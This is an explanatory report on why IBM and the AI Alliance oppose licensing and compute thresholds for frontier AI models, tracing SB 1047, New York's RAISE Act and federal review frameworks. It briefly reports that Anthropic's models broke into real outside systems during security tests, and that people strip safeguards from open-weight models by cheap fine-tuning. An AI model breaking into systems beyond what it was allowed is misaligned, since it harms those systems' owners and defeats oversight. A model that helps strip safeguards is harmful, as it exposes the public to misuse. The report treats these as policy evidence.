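# IBM, the AI Alliance and the case against licensing frontier AI models

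## What is the AI Alliance, and what was it formed to argue about?

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes AI models anyone can download and modify. IBM and Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. It runs technical projects on data, evaluation and safety. It has also campaigned against state bills that put legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, especially California's SB 1047 (2024) and New York's RAISE Act (2025). IBM, Meta and the Alliance each make statements in their own name, and none is bound by the others' positions.

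### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Many people, including the Alliance, call such models "open source", though the developer may keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private too, and users can reach the model only through a service that the developer controls. Weiss (2023) reported for Fortune, in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, that OpenAI, Google and Amazon all worked this way when the Alliance launched, and cited competition and safety as their reasons.

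Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually with far less computation than the original training. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on its own records without sending them to an outside company. Somebody else could fine-tune the same model to remove its safeguards, and the developer could do nothing about it. Supporters of open weights concede this. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including IBM and Meta, signed a joint statement asking US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", namely that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that people defending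 against AI-assisted cyberattacks need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

### Licences, thresholds and transparency duties

The dispute is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Under a licensing regime, a developer must get government permission before training or releasing certain models, and an official can refuse.

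A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic. The usual threshold in US state bills is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. The threshold determines only who the law covers, so the duties must be specified separately. These could include transparency duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, which require a developer to inform the government but not to wait for a response.

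A law can have a threshold without requiring a licence, as the RAISE Act does. The AI Alliance Association (2025), the coalition's lobbying arm, objected that the bill regulated developers by the number of FLOPs used in training. But the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed mostly imposes reporting duties. Developers must draw up safety plans, alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, and pay a fee to register with a new state office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Registration becomes licensing only if the office can turn a developer away. A law can also forbid the release of a model that is too dangerous, as an earlier text of the RAISE Act did, and let the developer make that judgement without seeking approval.

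A licence with no compute threshold is also possible, and the head of OpenAI proposed one to the US Senate in 2023.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry.

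Altman told the senators that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's transcript, records his tentative proposal that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". A capability threshold is hard to apply before a model exists. Compute is easier to estimate in advance, so it gives legislators a convenient but rough proxy.

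Montgomery instead asked for "precision regulation", IBM's name for regulating particular high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to build a desk or an airplane, with different rules depending on which they build. She called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications. But she also asked that developers be required to disclose technical information about a model's development, performance and training data. This requirement would apply whatever the model was later used for, so IBM's position in 2023 left room for at least some rules on the technology itself.

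The witnesses also disagreed over who should regulate AI. SecurityWeek reported that Altman and Marcus proposed a dedicated AI regulator and that Montgomery disagreed. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before their wide release, in a process similar to a clinical trial. Senators from both parties supported a new agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

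### The launch

Less than seven months later, IBM and Meta announced the AI Alliance. In its launch statement, the Alliance said its purpose was to support "open innovation and open science in AI" and set out six objectives. Members would build benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools, advance open models, encourage a wider range of AI hardware, support skills and academic research, and run initiatives and events to promote open development. They would also inform the public and policymakers about AI's benefits and risks and about "precision regulation", the phrase Montgomery had used in the Senate.

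None of the six mentions licences or compute thresholds. Judging by its founding document, the Alliance was formed to argue for open rather than closed development, and regulation was one topic within that. Its campaign against particular bills came afterwards. In a later statement on SB 1047, it dated its first public objections to May 2024.

It was fairly clear whom the alliance opposed. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, complained to Weiss that a "very small number of institutions" had dominated the past year's conversation about AI. Asked which ones, Gil replied, "You know who." The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) noted on launch day that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the group. Meta's Nick Clegg was more conciliatory in the launch statement, saying that shared tools would help everyone "whether models are shared openly or not".

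The published list of partners and collaborators had 57 names. It included chip and hardware makers (AMD, Intel, Dell, Cerebras) and firms whose business depends on open models, such as Hugging Face, which hosts them for download. More than a third of the names were universities or university institutes, among them Yale, Berkeley, ETH Zurich and the University of Tokyo. Public bodies also joined, including the US space agency NASA, the National Science Foundation, the European physics laboratory CERN and Singapore's research agency A*STAR. Joining did not necessarily mean opposing licensing. The National Science Foundation's director, for instance, welcomed a partnership to get computing resources and tools to researchers, and did not mention regulation.

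### Who speaks for the Alliance

The Alliance had not settled its governance when it launched, and Gil told Weiss that members might create a separate nonprofit. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofits. One is a research and education lab under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charitable and scientific bodies. The other is a technology and advocacy association under section 501(c)(6), which covers trade associations.

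The AI Alliance's *Privacy Policy* (2026) identifies the nonprofit lab as AI Alliance Community, Inc. and the trade association as the AI Alliance Innovation Association. The association has also called itself the AI Alliance Association and the Open Source AI Association. In late November 2026, a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page described the nonprofit's application for tax-exempt recognition as still pending, so its status is less settled than the 2025 announcement implied.

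The AI Alliance says an organisation can join the nonprofit for free but is expected to contribute time, talent or assets to at least one working group. The trade association charges dues in return for influence over policy. Under the tiers that the AI Alliance advertised in July 2026, a Platinum member gets a seat on the policy steering committee and a Gold member gets a vote for the policy committee. The dues fund a publicity campaign, explainers on policy topics, and briefings for Congress and federal agencies through 2026 and 2027. The association's stated reason is "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models".

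Members of the association automatically belong to the nonprofit, but the Alliance describes no rule that makes the nonprofit's members part of the association. The association's recruitment page nevertheless gives the whole coalition's figure of "200+ member organizations", with no separate count of the organisations that pay dues.

This makes it hard to know whom a lobbying letter represents. In its letter of 10 June 2025 against the RAISE Act, the association describes the senders as "representatives of the open source AI community", including academic experts and nonprofits. But the only signature is "The AI Alliance Association", and the letter names no member. It is also dated ten days before the association's incorporation was announced. When the Alliance bought advertisements against the same bill that November, The Verge asked member universities whether they had known they were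 part of such a campaign. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that only Northeastern University replied, and that it gave no comment before publication. Silence is weak evidence either way, but unless a member has signed something itself, it is safest to attribute the association's letters only to the association.

### Technical work

Lobbying is only part of the Alliance's work, and probably the smaller part for many members. The coalition had 205 organisations in 29 countries working on more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's invitation to a 2026 briefing, *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. Field mentions a catalogue of "trustworthy" datasets and a ranked list of AI safety priorities. The Alliance also works on tests for AI models, including a benchmark for models that interpret satellite and other geographic data.

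The largest undertaking is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026) launched in April 2026 with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former Meta scientist, as chief science advisor. It is meant to let institutions in different countries train a frontier open model together without pooling their data. Each site trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the updated weights. The AI Alliance reported that in a first trial, which ended on 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models this way without any training data leaving a site. The trial shows that the exchange can work across borders, but it is a long way from producing a frontier model.

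Tapestry also makes the two bodies harder to separate. The trade association raises money for the project and lists it as one of its three areas of focus, alongside policy and industry advocacy. If the partners ever produce an open frontier model, it would be the kind of model that compute thresholds are meant to cover.

### Leadership in late 2026, and the question of Meta

IBM and Meta began as equals in the new structure. Anthony Annunziata of IBM was to co-chair both boards with a Meta representative whom the Alliance did not name. The boards the Alliance has listed since then look quite different.

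| Date | Nonprofit board | Trade association board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata (IBM) and a Meta representative as co-chairs; Jose Plehn (BrightQuery), Greg Lindahl (Common Crawl), Rebecca Weiss (MLCommons), a representative of ETH Zurich | Annunziata and a Meta representative as co-chairs; Christopher Nguyen (Aitomatic), Sean Hughes (ServiceNow) |
| June 2026 | Annunziata, Rebecca Weiss, Plehn, Lindahl, Nguyen | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
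| August 2026 | Annunziata as chair; Nguyen, LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | Annunziata |
| 29 November 2026 | Nguyen, LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | No names listed |

Annunziata's name disappeared from the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page some time between August and late November, and none of the Alliance's blog posts from those months is about the change. That leaves the published list with no one from either founding company on either board, and no one named as responsible for the body that lobbies. There may be a gap between appointments, or the page may just need updating.

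IBM is still involved in the AI Alliance. The Alliance's lead for Europe works at IBM Research in Zurich, and IBM hosted an Alliance meeting in New York in October 2026. IBM has also joined other groups, including the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for defensive AI tools that the chipmaker Nvidia organised in July 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). That coalition is separate from the AI Alliance, despite the similar name.

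Meta's role is less clear, because the public record shows it as a member in name but with no visible part in running the Alliance. The trade association still listed Meta among its members in July 2026, but no current Meta employee appears on the boards or the staff list. LeCun no longer represents the company, since he left to co-found a startup, AMI Labs. Meta may still have people in the working groups or on the steering committee, which had seats for 20 member organisations in 2025. The company has not given up on open weights. It signed the joint statement of July 2026, and in August International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) reported that it would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models.

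## Why do IBM and the Alliance oppose licences and compute thresholds?

IBM makes its case most fully in an essay by Arvind Krishna, its chairman and chief executive. He asked Congress for "smart regulation" with three tenets: regulate the risks of AI rather than its algorithms, hold the people who create and deploy it accountable, and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. The AI Alliance Association separately objected to compute thresholds in its criticism of the RAISE Act. Between them they have made four main arguments, some of which are much stronger against a licence than against a threshold.

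### Regulating uses instead of models

Krishna's first tenet is the precision regulation that Montgomery recommended to the Senate. She contrasted a chatbot that suggests restaurants with a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job, and wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. A few weeks later, Montgomery (2023) gave senators more detail in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*. Official guidance would define which uses are inherently high-risk. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, and assess the impact of AI systems in the high-risk areas. Regulatory agencies with technical expertise would enforce the rules, and individuals would have no right to sue under them. Federal law would override state laws on the same subjects. IBM still wanted this in October 2025, when Krishna said he was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's proposed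 moratorium on state AI bills had failed, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*.

Krishna's precedent is the computer chip. "We have never licensed the invention of new chips," he wrote, and governments instead regulate when, where and how people use them. Regulating where chips are used can still involve licences. The United States requires licences to export its most advanced chips to certain countries, and identifies those chips largely by their technical performance. Export controls can work on chips because inventing a chip and shipping it are separate steps, whereas publishing an open-weight model's weights makes them available everywhere at once. A licence to release weights would therefore be more like an export licence than a licence to invent, so the chip precedent counts only against a licence to train a model.

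Rules about uses work best when the user is a bank, an employer or a police force, because a regulator can find and inspect it. Someone who wants a model's help to break into a company's network will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments. That use is already a crime, so the question is whether punishing people afterwards is enough. Krishna told Axios that existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection could stop a lot of deliberate misuse. That is plausible for ordinary fraud, but less so for single attacks that do great damage or attacks from countries beyond the reach of US prosecutors.

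Harm can also occur before a model has any users. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. No lender or employer was involved, so a list of high-risk uses would not have applied. IBM could reply that hacking is already illegal and that the developer should be held responsible, but a rule that holds developers responsible goes somewhat beyond regulating uses alone.

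### Fixed costs and large firms

Krishna argued that licences would raise costs, disadvantage smaller companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". He called this a form of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

The reasoning is that much of the cost of a licence is fixed. Whatever its size, a developer has to hire lawyers, run tests and wait months for approval. If a licence cost a hypothetical $5 million, it would add half a percent to a $1 billion training budget but 50 percent to a $10 million one. Krishna gave no estimate of the real cost, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

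Requiring licences only for models above a certain compute or cost would exempt small developers, so the developer with $10 million would pay nothing. This makes the cost argument awkward to combine with the case against thresholds, because a threshold would keep the burden off small developers. SB 1047 used both compute and cost to define the models it covered. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so these laws do not show how licences would affect competition.

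The AI Alliance Association has a better answer to the exemption for small firms, which is that startups often build on open models that much larger companies train. If legal risk leads those companies to stop releasing their weights, the startups lose the models even though the law never applied to them. How likely this is depends on the duties the law imposes. A requirement to report incidents gives a developer little reason to withhold a model, but open-ended liability or an official's refusal could easily lead it to do so.

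It is also unclear how much competition open models create. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argued that open models have not genuinely disrupted the dominant firms and should not get special treatment. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press was more positive about their economic effects, because entrepreneurs can adapt them to specialised uses, but it also opposed exempting them from risk rules.

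A more recent case suggests that government review can favour large firms even when it is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the Trump administration completed a framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026, but the administration kept the text secret. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. This supports Krishna's worry, though the advantage came from secrecy rather than fixed costs, and the government could remove it by publishing the rules.

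### Training compute as a measure of risk

In its letter against the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance Association called the number of FLOPs used in training "a bad proxy for actual risk". It argued that developers learn to do more with less computation, and that small, efficient models already compete with the largest ones.

To illustrate the problem, suppose that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. The table gives the training compute that a newcomer would need to match two existing models, one trained with 10^26 FLOP and the other with 10^27.

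| Years since the original | To match the 10^26 model | To match the 10^27 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer that matches the smaller model even a few months later has no obligations under the law, although its model can do everything the original could. After two years, matching the smaller model takes only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute needed to match the larger model falls below the threshold after a little over two years.

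Developers could shorten these times through distillation attacks, in which they send a rival's model large numbers of unauthorised or deceptive queries to copy its capabilities. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank, described the practice in July 2026 while discussing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It suggested that the gap between leading proprietary and open-weight models might now be quarters rather than years.

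A compute threshold can still be useful without measuring risk precisely, because it only has to select which developers the government should look at. An income cutoff for tax audits can similarly be useful even if most people above it are honest. The first developer to reach a new capability will usually need the most compute, so a threshold tends to catch the model that nobody yet understands. The government can use what it learns from that model to prepare for later models that need less compute, though it won't have much time if they arrive within a few quarters.

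Legislators can also revise the threshold. If they lower it as training becomes more efficient, the law covers more and smaller developers each year, which strengthens Krishna's argument about costs. If they leave it unchanged, the law gradually comes to cover only the newest and largest models. That suits a law meant to examine new capabilities, but it works poorly for one meant to keep a known danger out of circulation.

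IBM often cites falling costs, but many of its figures are for running models, not for the compute needed to train them. Krishna (2025), in *IBM CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, did give one example about training. He cited news reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on 2,000 Nvidia chips for about $6 million, when many people had assumed that a cutting-edge model cost over $1 billion. The 30-fold savings at IBM that he mentioned in the same piece were on inference, which means running a finished model.

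His later figures are also about inference. In *IBM CEO*, Krishna (2026) described a test in which AI agents designed hardware for quantum error correction. An open-weight model produced a design with a 52-fold speedup for $26, while a leading proprietary model achieved a 204-fold speedup for $299. The test doesn't show how much computation went into training either model. It also gives some reason to doubt that open models have caught up with the best proprietary ones, since the proprietary model's speedup was almost four times as large.

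The same article points to a weakness in thresholds that the Alliance's letter did not mention. IBM used the open-weight model to run 3,000 agents at once. What people can do with a model depends partly on how much computation they use to run it, which a threshold based on training computation does not measure.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, uses a different measure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. This addresses the Alliance's complaint, since a small and efficient model can qualify. But developers can't apply the test themselves, as they can with a FLOP count, so they have to ask the government whether a model falls under the order.

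### Open weights and security

Krishna's essay lists security among the benefits of an open AI ecosystem but explains little. The joint statement of July 2026 gives a fuller argument, citing defenders' needs and the danger of single points of failure. A bank, for example, can use an open-weight model to search its software for flaws without showing the code to outsiders. Independent researchers can experiment on the weights directly instead of relying on what the developer chooses to reveal.

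The argument draws heavily on open source software, where anyone can read the code, find a flaw and offer a repair. The comparison is weaker for AI models. A model's weights are billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Repairs are the bigger difficulty. Software users install fixes because they want to be safe, but if a developer releases a safer version of an open model that helps attackers, the attackers can keep the old version or fine-tune the new one. Attackers also misuse closed models, but the developer can close their accounts or change the model for everyone.

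So the security argument depends on whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and Krishna gave no evidence on that. The answer probably depends on timing. If defenders get a new capability some months before everyone else, they can repair the weaknesses it exposes. Similarly, the June 2026 order allows for "trusted partners" to get early access to the models it covers and strengthen critical infrastructure. Developers could still publish the weights after such a delay.

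The security argument is therefore much stronger against a ban than against a review. The Tech Policy Press article made a similar point about an industry campaign for open models, which responded to some officials' suggestions that they would restrict Chinese open models. The article agreed that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but argued that this was no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk.

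### Who should be liable

Krishna's second tenet, that the law should hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable, seems to put IBM at odds with the Alliance. He also warned against repeating Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. But in 2025 the AI Alliance Association objected that the RAISE Act would make open-source developers "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent".

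The two positions are consistent if whoever controls how AI is used is responsible for the results. In one of Krishna's examples, a company that uses AI in hiring must still obey employment discrimination law. In another, a developer who creates a financial algorithm that promotes fraud is held responsible for the harm. In both examples, the responsible company chose how the technology would be used. Montgomery likewise told senators that rules should target whoever is "best equipped to remediate problems". The association argued that with open models this is the company that deploys the model or builds an application on it, because the original developer controls neither.

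This reconciles them only partly. A developer has complete control of a model until it releases the weights. Before then, it can test the model for dangerous abilities and decide not to publish. If responsibility follows control, the developer should answer for how carefully it decided whether to release the model, even if it can't answer for everything strangers do with it afterwards. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility just by releasing the weights.

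They also differ over liability. Montgomery told senators that AI did not need a new liability framework, because existing common law could settle most cases. In negligence cases, American courts commonly ask whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, sometimes including harm caused through another person's misconduct. Krishna also opposed any broad liability shield that would apply "irrespective of reasonable care". The association, however, complained that the RAISE Act rested on "untested concepts", such as whether developers could reasonably foresee and prevent harmful uses. The complaint has some force, because courts have little experience of applying that idea to AI models. But IBM's trust in existing law is hard to reconcile with the association's objection to one of the common law's usual tests.

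The gap over disclosure is smaller. The association dismissed the RAISE Act's safety protocol as "busy work", and its letter contains no equivalent of the technical disclosures Montgomery had wanted from developers. But the protocol and the disclosures would cover different things, so someone could consistently support one and oppose the other.

### Krishna on government review in 2026

By 2026 Krishna was willing to accept some government scrutiny of models themselves. The government was then examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. In an interview that year for Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said these reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in the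 AI race. He also repeated the older argument that regulators in banking, healthcare and telecoms already look at how companies use AI.

A security review assesses what a model can do before anyone has settled on a use, so it isn't precision regulation. It is a licence only if officials can refuse approval, and Krishna didn't say whether he would let them.

Krishna (2026) also welcomed the executive order on the day President Trump signed it. In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, he applauded its work on cybersecurity and stressed the need to protect open source software, but did not mention the review of models. Most of the order's binding instructions are for federal agencies, which must strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. For developers, the White House asked only for a voluntary framework, in which they could give the government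 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. IBM could therefore support the whole order and still oppose licences, and 30 days is roughly the "few weeks" that Krishna had in mind.

It is harder to tell how voluntary the review is in practice. The administration had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. A voluntary review can work like a licence if developers expect trouble from the government for skipping it. But the review may not cover the models that IBM and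 the Alliance most want to protect. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the guidelines exempt US companies' open-weight models.

Krishna still warns against over-regulation. In IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), an interview from 16 November, he praised India for its restraint and said over-regulation in Europe had left "no ecosystem at all". This is an exaggeration, and an odd one for IBM, because the European Union's AI Act sorts many uses of AI by risk, much as Montgomery recommended. The Act also adds separate duties for general-purpose models, and Krishna didn't say which part he blamed.

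Two weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger measures than a quick review. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers and let the government block risky training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, singled out Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as an opponent. Huang had disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open source. Neither IBM nor the Alliance appears to have responded publicly by early December.

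Krishna's third tenet seems to rule out a government power to block training, but some of the supporting arguments don't apply well here. The proposal is aimed at frontier developers, so it would place little direct burden on small ones. It would also apply whether or not a developer meant to publish the weights. IBM would have to rely mainly on the claim that governments should regulate uses, and a model still in training has no uses yet. Montgomery gave the Senate a more direct argument in 2023, when she rejected a proposed six-month pause on the grounds that "these systems are within our control today". The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 make that harder to assume.

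## Were the Alliance's objections to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act accurate?

The accuracy of the Alliance's objections depends a lot on when it made them. It first objected to SB 1047 in May 2024, and California's legislators rewrote much of the bill before passing it at the end of August. Some of the criticism was right in May but out of date by the time the Alliance called for a veto. In New York, the AI Alliance Association wrote against the RAISE Act two days before the state Senate passed it, and the largest changes to the bill came afterwards.

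### How SB 1047 changed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It required the developer to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down before training began. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. The developer made that judgement itself, though an outside auditor had to check its compliance every year.

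Earlier versions of SB 1047 were harder on open-weight models. The table compares the final bill with the texts the California Legislature published on 8 April and 5 June, and with the amendments in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

| | 8 April | 5 June | Committee, 18 June | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
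| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone else the developer | No amount | Over 25% of the original training compute | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million |
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | All those held by "a person" | Those held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, except under standard licences | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only those the developer controls |

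### The objections of May 2024

*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page against the bill from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes the Alliance as objecting to "technically infeasible requirements". The shutdown rule fits that description. In mid-May it still covered every copy of a model on computers in the possession of "a person", which the bill defined as any individual or organisation. Taken literally, the rule required a developer to be able to stop copies running on strangers' computers, which is impossible once the weights are public. The duty ended if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had hazardous capabilities, but that was a demanding test for a model larger than any that then existed.

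Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly criticizes the bill's opponents, and states that earlier versions had "unambiguously" limited the shutdown rule to models under the developer's control. The April and May wording does not support this, because the California Legislature did not replace "a person" until 5 June. By then the bill also had an exception for models licensed on standard terms without negotiation, as open-weight models usually are.

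The Alliance also had good reason in May to worry about fine-tuning. As Brookings acknowledged, the 16 May text let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. Smaller developers had reason to worry too, because the bill then had no cost threshold. It covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, however little it cost to develop. This performance test would have covered the small, efficient models that the Association later said compute thresholds miss. Legislators removed it when they added the $100 million test.

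### The Assembly committee's analysis

The Assembly committee thought many critics had misread the bill. Its analysis denied that SB 1047 created a "state-sponsored licensing regime", banned models above a compute threshold or imposed exorbitant costs on startups. It said the open source community could "rest easy", because developers would only need to be able to shut down models they controlled. But the committee's own amendment was less clear. It limited this requirement to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings noted this ambiguity, which legislators removed in August.

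The denial about licensing was correct at the time, since the bill did not require any official to approve a model. But one of the committee's amendments would have come close to a licence. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The auditor would have been a private firm, but it could have refused to issue the certificate. The final bill dropped the certificate and kept only the annual audit.

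The committee was also less reassuring about fine-tuning. Under its amendments, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computation that made the original a covered model. In its analysis, the committee said it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold.

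### Who answers for an open-weight release

Suppose a company trains a model with just over 10^26 FLOP on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text in which developers measure training data, and then publishes its weights. The committee took the 13 trillion figure from leaked specifications for GPT-4, which it warned might not be reliable. It also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

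If each token needs as much computation in fine-tuning as in the original training, those 200,000 tokens take

10^26 × (200,000 ÷ 13 trillion) ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

The threshold for transferring responsibility is about 20 million times higher. Under the committee's text, responsibility for the published model would work like this:

| What someone does with the weights | Fine-tuning compute | Who is responsible as developer |
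|---|---|---|
| Runs an unmodified copy | None | The original company |
| Fine-tunes on 200,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP | The original company |
| Fine-tunes on 1 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP | The original company |
| Fine-tunes on 4 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Whoever did the fine-tuning |

The company's duties concerned only critical harms, so they would not have covered people using these copies for ordinary fraud or to run a defamatory chatbot. It would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause a critical harm.

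A change in behaviour after 200,000 tokens isn't necessarily dangerous, so the committee's comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. But Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from the open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer would therefore have to assume that somebody will remove them, and consider what the model can do without them. It can test this by removing the safeguards itself before release, though it can't try every dataset that others might use.

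That makes the duty difficult but not impossible. A model that couldn't do much harm even without its safeguards could still be released openly, but the bill was a serious obstacle for a model that was safe only because of safeguards its users could remove. The Alliance was right that this burden fell mainly on open developers, because a closed developer can keep its safeguards in place. Whether the burden was "undue", as the Alliance later put it, depends on how dangerous such a model would be without its safeguards.

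### The final bill and the veto

The August amendments met several of the objections. They required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". They also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

The bill's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excludes the cheap modifications that had worried the committee. It was probably a drafting error, because the bill still required developers to assess the risks of post-training modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

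Enforcement was more complicated than either side suggested. According to Brookings, the attorney general could now sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The bill's text places a similar condition on the largest fines, which were up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, but not on injunctions. The attorney general could apparently have asked a court to stop a release, but would have had to show that the developer was breaking the law.

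When the AI Alliance called for a veto, it said its concerns from May "remain" and mentioned none of the amendments. By then the objection about shutdown was no longer valid. The statement did avoid claiming that the bill applied directly to startups, which Brookings called potentially the most widespread misrepresentation. The Alliance said instead that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones. This was a prediction about how large developers would respond, so the bill's text alone could not disprove it. A business coalition went further in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), calling the bill "fundamentally flawed" and saying that clarification could not fix it.

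Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly for reasons different from the Alliance's. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to IBM's case for precision regulation. But he did not reject all rules for developers. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes him as writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted". According to the California State Senate, he also convened an expert working group on frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed.

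### The letter against the RAISE Act

The AI Alliance Association said in its letter of 10 June 2025 that the RAISE Act would probably be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It expected providers of free models to prohibit New York companies from using them, which would force those companies to pay for something else or use outdated models.

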